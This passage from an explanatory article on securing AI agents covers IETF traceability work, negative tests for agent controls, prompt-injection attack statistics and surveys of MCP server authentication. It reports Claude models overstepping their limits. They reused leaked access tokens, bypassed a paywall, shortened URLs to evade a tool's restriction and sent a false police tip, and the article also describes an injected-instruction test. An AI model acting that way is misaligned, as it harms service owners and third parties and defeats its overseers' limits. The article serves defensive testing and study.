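In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT asked the IETF to start a working group on such records, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). In their architecture draft's example, a person asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

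Kühlewind (2026) argues in the session request *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but offer no common way to connect a user's intention with the permissions and actions that followed. The proposed group would define a data format for the records and a way to carry the linking information in web requests, and perhaps in OAuth tokens.

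Critics asked whether this work needs a new group. Thomas Fossati, quoted in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), saw considerable overlap with WIMSE, OAuth and other IETF work. The objection has some force, since Kühlewind's request lists six areas of overlapping technology. The proponents answer that they would reuse those standards and add only the links between them. That seems reasonable for the record format, which is not the main task of any existing group, but less reasonable for new fields in OAuth tokens, which the OAuth group would want to control.

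In a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses an API key, a cookie or a home-made session token instead of OAuth, as many services still do. The proposed web headers could carry the job number across such a step, but any program along the way could change them unless they are signed.

The IETF declined the first request for a session on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September, and AUDIT got its session at the November meeting. According to the IETF agenda, the chairs allowed no presentations of finished solutions and reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope. Jonathan Rosenberg was to present the case for ordinary users and Warren Kumari the case for companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele was to discuss the auditing of speech and text.

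The architecture is still an individual draft, and its field names are placeholders. The repair company and the mobile operator can get much of the benefit now if they agree on a job number, include it in every order, and each keep a signed copy of what the other sent.

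## Testing whether the controls hold

Good logs help after something has gone wrong. The repair company can also test its controls before it lets its agent spend money and send out footage, by making requests that the controls should block.

### Six requests that should fail

The tests need a test registry, an analyst willing to take part, and a copy of the operator's reservation system with two test lines. The tester starts with a valid order for line 117. It has to succeed, so that a system that refuses everything fails the test.

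| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Control that should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Sends an order with the repair agent's identity token but signs it with another key | Status 401, no reservation | The operator's signature check |
| Expired token | Sends a correctly signed order with an access token that expired ten minutes ago | Status 401, no reservation | The reservation system's expiry check |
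| Wrong service | Sends an order with a token for the operator's outage notices | Status 401, no reservation | The reservation system's audience check |
| Withdrawn record | Revokes the analyst's registry record, then gives the agent footage to send | The agent's code stops before it connects | The repair company's status check |
| Second line | Sends a correctly signed order for line 118 with a token for line 117 | Status 403, no reservation | The operator's check of the permission |
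| Injected instruction | Puts text in a damage report telling the agent to send the next customer's clip too | No second clip leaves the company | The repair company's rule on untrusted text, or an employee's approval |

Each bad order should differ from the valid one in a single respect. The wrong-service test should use a token from the operator's own authorisation server that is identical to the valid one except for its audience. If the token came from the analysis company, the operator might reject the unfamiliar issuer without checking the audience. The tester should also read the reason for each refusal in the log and check the reservation list, since a faulty system might book the line and still return an error.

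Many systems accept a token for a few minutes after it expires because clocks differ, so the tester has to wait longer than that. The registry test needs an agent that has worked with this analyst before and has saved the analyst's address and a valid token. The analyst's service would still accept the footage, so the only safeguard is the repair company's own code.

The injected instruction also passes every check at the analysis company, because a genuine agent is using a valid token for a permitted action. If the model ignores the instruction, the tester learns nothing about the company's rule. A better test replaces the model with a short script that always follows the instruction, then checks whether the code blocks the upload. Separate runs with the real model can then measure how often it follows the instruction.

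All of these tests have to run on a network that cannot reach real customers. Telling the agent that it is in a test is not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

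The six tests don't cover manipulated listings, excess permissions or leaks, which need tests of their own.

### How much a pass proves

A signature check is ordinary code and should give the same result for the same forged order every time. A tester therefore learns more by sending that order once to every server that takes reservations than by sending it 100 times to one server. The tester should also vary the forgery, for instance by leaving out the signature.

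A language model may respond differently to the same text on each run, so one pass means little. Suppose the real model ignores the injected instruction in 100 independent trials. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 100 clean trials 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%
```

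The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the company would need about 300 clean trials to get it down to 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

A small number of trials can easily miss rare behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 100 trials would have about a 99% chance of missing the behaviour. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour.

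The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what the agent will encounter in use. A hundred runs with one injected sentence test only one attack. An attacker can try many sentences, keep the one that works and use it every time, so the 3% limit does not apply to attackers who adapt.

### Hijacking results since January 2025

Test results depend heavily on the attacker. In NIST's tests of January 2025, the best earlier attack hijacked an agent in 11% of cases, while a new attack developed for that agent succeeded in 81%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

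*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. These rates are far below NIST's 81%, but the two tests used different tasks and rules, so the difference doesn't measure how much models improved between them.

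A rate per attempt can also look reassuring when the attacker has many attempts. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic reported results against a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The third column shows what the first rate would imply if attempts were independent:

| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded at least once | Expected if attempts were independent |
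|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap in the last row suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others. The repair company's agent might face either kind, so an average is a poor guide to its risk. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may resist attacks better, but the company would still have to test its own set-up.

Controls outside the model limit what a hijacking can achieve. For example, the label checks that Costa and colleagues tested blocked harmful actions even when the model had followed an injected instruction. The repair company should assume that its model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and spend most of its testing time on the code that must block the resulting calls.

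### When the agent works around a limit

An agent may also overstep when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts such cases into four categories: exploiting software flaws to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches and data collection.

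Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos 5 looked through the configuration of a local government's online property map, took access tokens that still worked, and queried the map's server directly. In another, the same model got a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee.

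A case in Georgia that Anthropic confirmed later that month fits the second description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) cites the Guardian's account that an old version of the agency's website issued access tokens to visitors. The agency wanted a fee for the data, but its server would send them to anyone with one of these tokens. The data were total vote counts, and Anthropic says Claude didn't access individual voter records. A person who knew how to read web traffic could have done the same. Agents make such gaps more serious because they search for alternatives quickly and may do so without being asked.

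The same could happen with the uplink. If the 5-euro limit exists only in the agent's instructions and the operator quotes 6 euros, the agent might book two shorter sessions at 3 euros each and report success. A limit on total spending, enforced in the company's code or the operator's system, would block the second booking. A seventh test is therefore needed, which involves no attacker. The tester sets the price at 6 euros and checks whether the agent stops and reports the problem.

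Services can't enforce every limit. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but they didn't mention submitting forms. The model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved killing through a police web form. The police want anonymous tips, so their website had no good reason to refuse this one. A block on submitting forms from the test environment would have stopped it.

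The link-shortening cases show that limits on the agent's own side can fail to prevent what they are meant to prevent. According to PyTorchKR, the tool restricted the length of web addresses, so Claude shortened them with a free service. The tool enforced its rule correctly, but the rule limited only the length of the address, not what the agent could reach or send with it. A company should therefore test both whether the tool rejects the forbidden input and whether the agent can get the forbidden result another way.

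Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the described cases. These tests are useful, but they show little about whether the tools would block a new workaround, because the builders already knew the cases. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

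PyTorchKR adds that Anthropic thinks stating the permitted targets and actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Clearer instructions are worth having, but the Philadelphia list of prohibitions already looked fairly thorough.

### What surveys of live systems find

Most public data about how agents log in to tools concern MCP servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports the most quoted figures, which are that 53% of servers rely on fixed keys or long-lived personal tokens and 8.5% use OAuth. The study, done for the security company Astrix, used a language model to classify the README files (introductory pages for users) of 5,205 public GitHub repositories, and didn't test any running servers.

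About 30% of those repositories did not contain a real MCP server, which leaves roughly 3,600. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the researchers sorted by popularity, so well-known projects are over-represented. For another 26.4% of servers, the model found a mention of credentials but couldn't identify the type. If all of those used OAuth, its share would be about 35%, and if they all used fixed keys, the fixed-key share would be about 79%. Fixed keys are more common than OAuth either way, but the 8.5% figure for OAuth is much less certain than it looks. Astrix sells tools for managing such keys.

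The largest of the newer scans looked at running servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each an MCP greeting. They got valid replies from 7,973:

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
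| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The figures of 8.5% and 30%, seven months apart, don't show that OAuth use rose, because the two studies sampled different servers. Skverer studied published code, including servers that run on the user's own machine, while Zhou and colleagues studied servers that anyone can reach over the internet. The studies also partly measured different connections. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools need an API key for the service behind them because that service doesn't support OAuth. An agent might therefore log in to an MCP server with OAuth while the server uses a fixed key to reach the service behind it, and the two studies would classify this setup differently.

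Unauthenticated servers aren't always dangerous. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues inspected were for tests or demonstrations, but one that its owner had meant to be internal exposed more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers and found at least one in every server they tested, 325 in total. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of them, involved automatic registration, in which a program signs itself up with an authorisation server. Some servers let an anonymous program register any return address, which an attacker can use to steal login codes, much as in the attack on a shared MCP gateway.

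The 100% figure applies to only 119 servers, about 5% of the 2,428 that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers with automatic registration, and the owners of servers without it may be more careful. They also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. Their nine types of flaw don't include accepting a token meant for another service, so their results can't be used to predict how often servers would fail the wrong-service test.

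Neither method reveals much about private deployments. Public code doesn't show whether a company has put a gateway in front of a server, how often it changes the keys, or what those keys permit. Okta's *Threat Research* finds, for example, that three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can use a fixed API key, but it doesn't show how many customers use one. Scans from outside don't reach internal networks. Private servers may be better protected than public ones, or worse if their owners assume nobody can reach them.

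A larger scan of the same kind wouldn't help, because the main uncertainty is which servers the search engines miss. With 7,973 servers, random error in the 40.55% is only about one percentage point. To learn about private systems, researchers would have to choose companies at random, get permission to list all their agents and servers, and inspect a random sample from each list. Companies with something to hide would probably refuse permission.

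### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How common a setting or flaw is among the systems it reached | Private systems, and whether anyone exploits the flaw |
| Experiment | Whether a control stops a particular attack in a particular set-up | Attacks nobody tried, and how often they occur in practice |
| Incident report | That a failure can happen outside a planned test | How often it happens, and cases nobody noticed |
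| Formal analysis | Whether any attack within a mathematical model breaks a stated property | Coding mistakes, wrong settings and anything left out of the model |

The number of incidents reported depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's first scan for the security-test incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, and further searching found the milder cases in the October report. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access.

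Formal analysis can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For the uplink order, an analyst would write each message and check as exact rules. In the usual model, the attacker can read, block, change and invent messages, but can't break the cryptography. The analyst then states a property, such as "if the operator accepts an order at some price, the agent signed an order at that price", and either proves it or finds a series of steps that violates it. Software can do much of the search. The analyst would find, for instance, that a basic WIMSE proof token doesn't protect the price.

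Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) analysed OAuth this way in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. They found four attacks, proposed fixes and proved the corrected protocol secure within their model. One attack makes a program mistake one authorisation server for another and send a login code to the attacker. This is a greater concern for agents than for programs that always use the same server, because agents may encounter new ones during a task.

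A proof about OAuth doesn't automatically cover a chain of services. In some of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, the first login used a safeguard against stolen codes, but the server's own login to the next service didn't. AIMS combines many standards, so somebody would have to analyse the combination as well as each standard.

The stated property does not cover prompt injection. If injected text causes the model to order an unnecessary uplink for 5 euros, the agent did sign that order, so the proof still holds.
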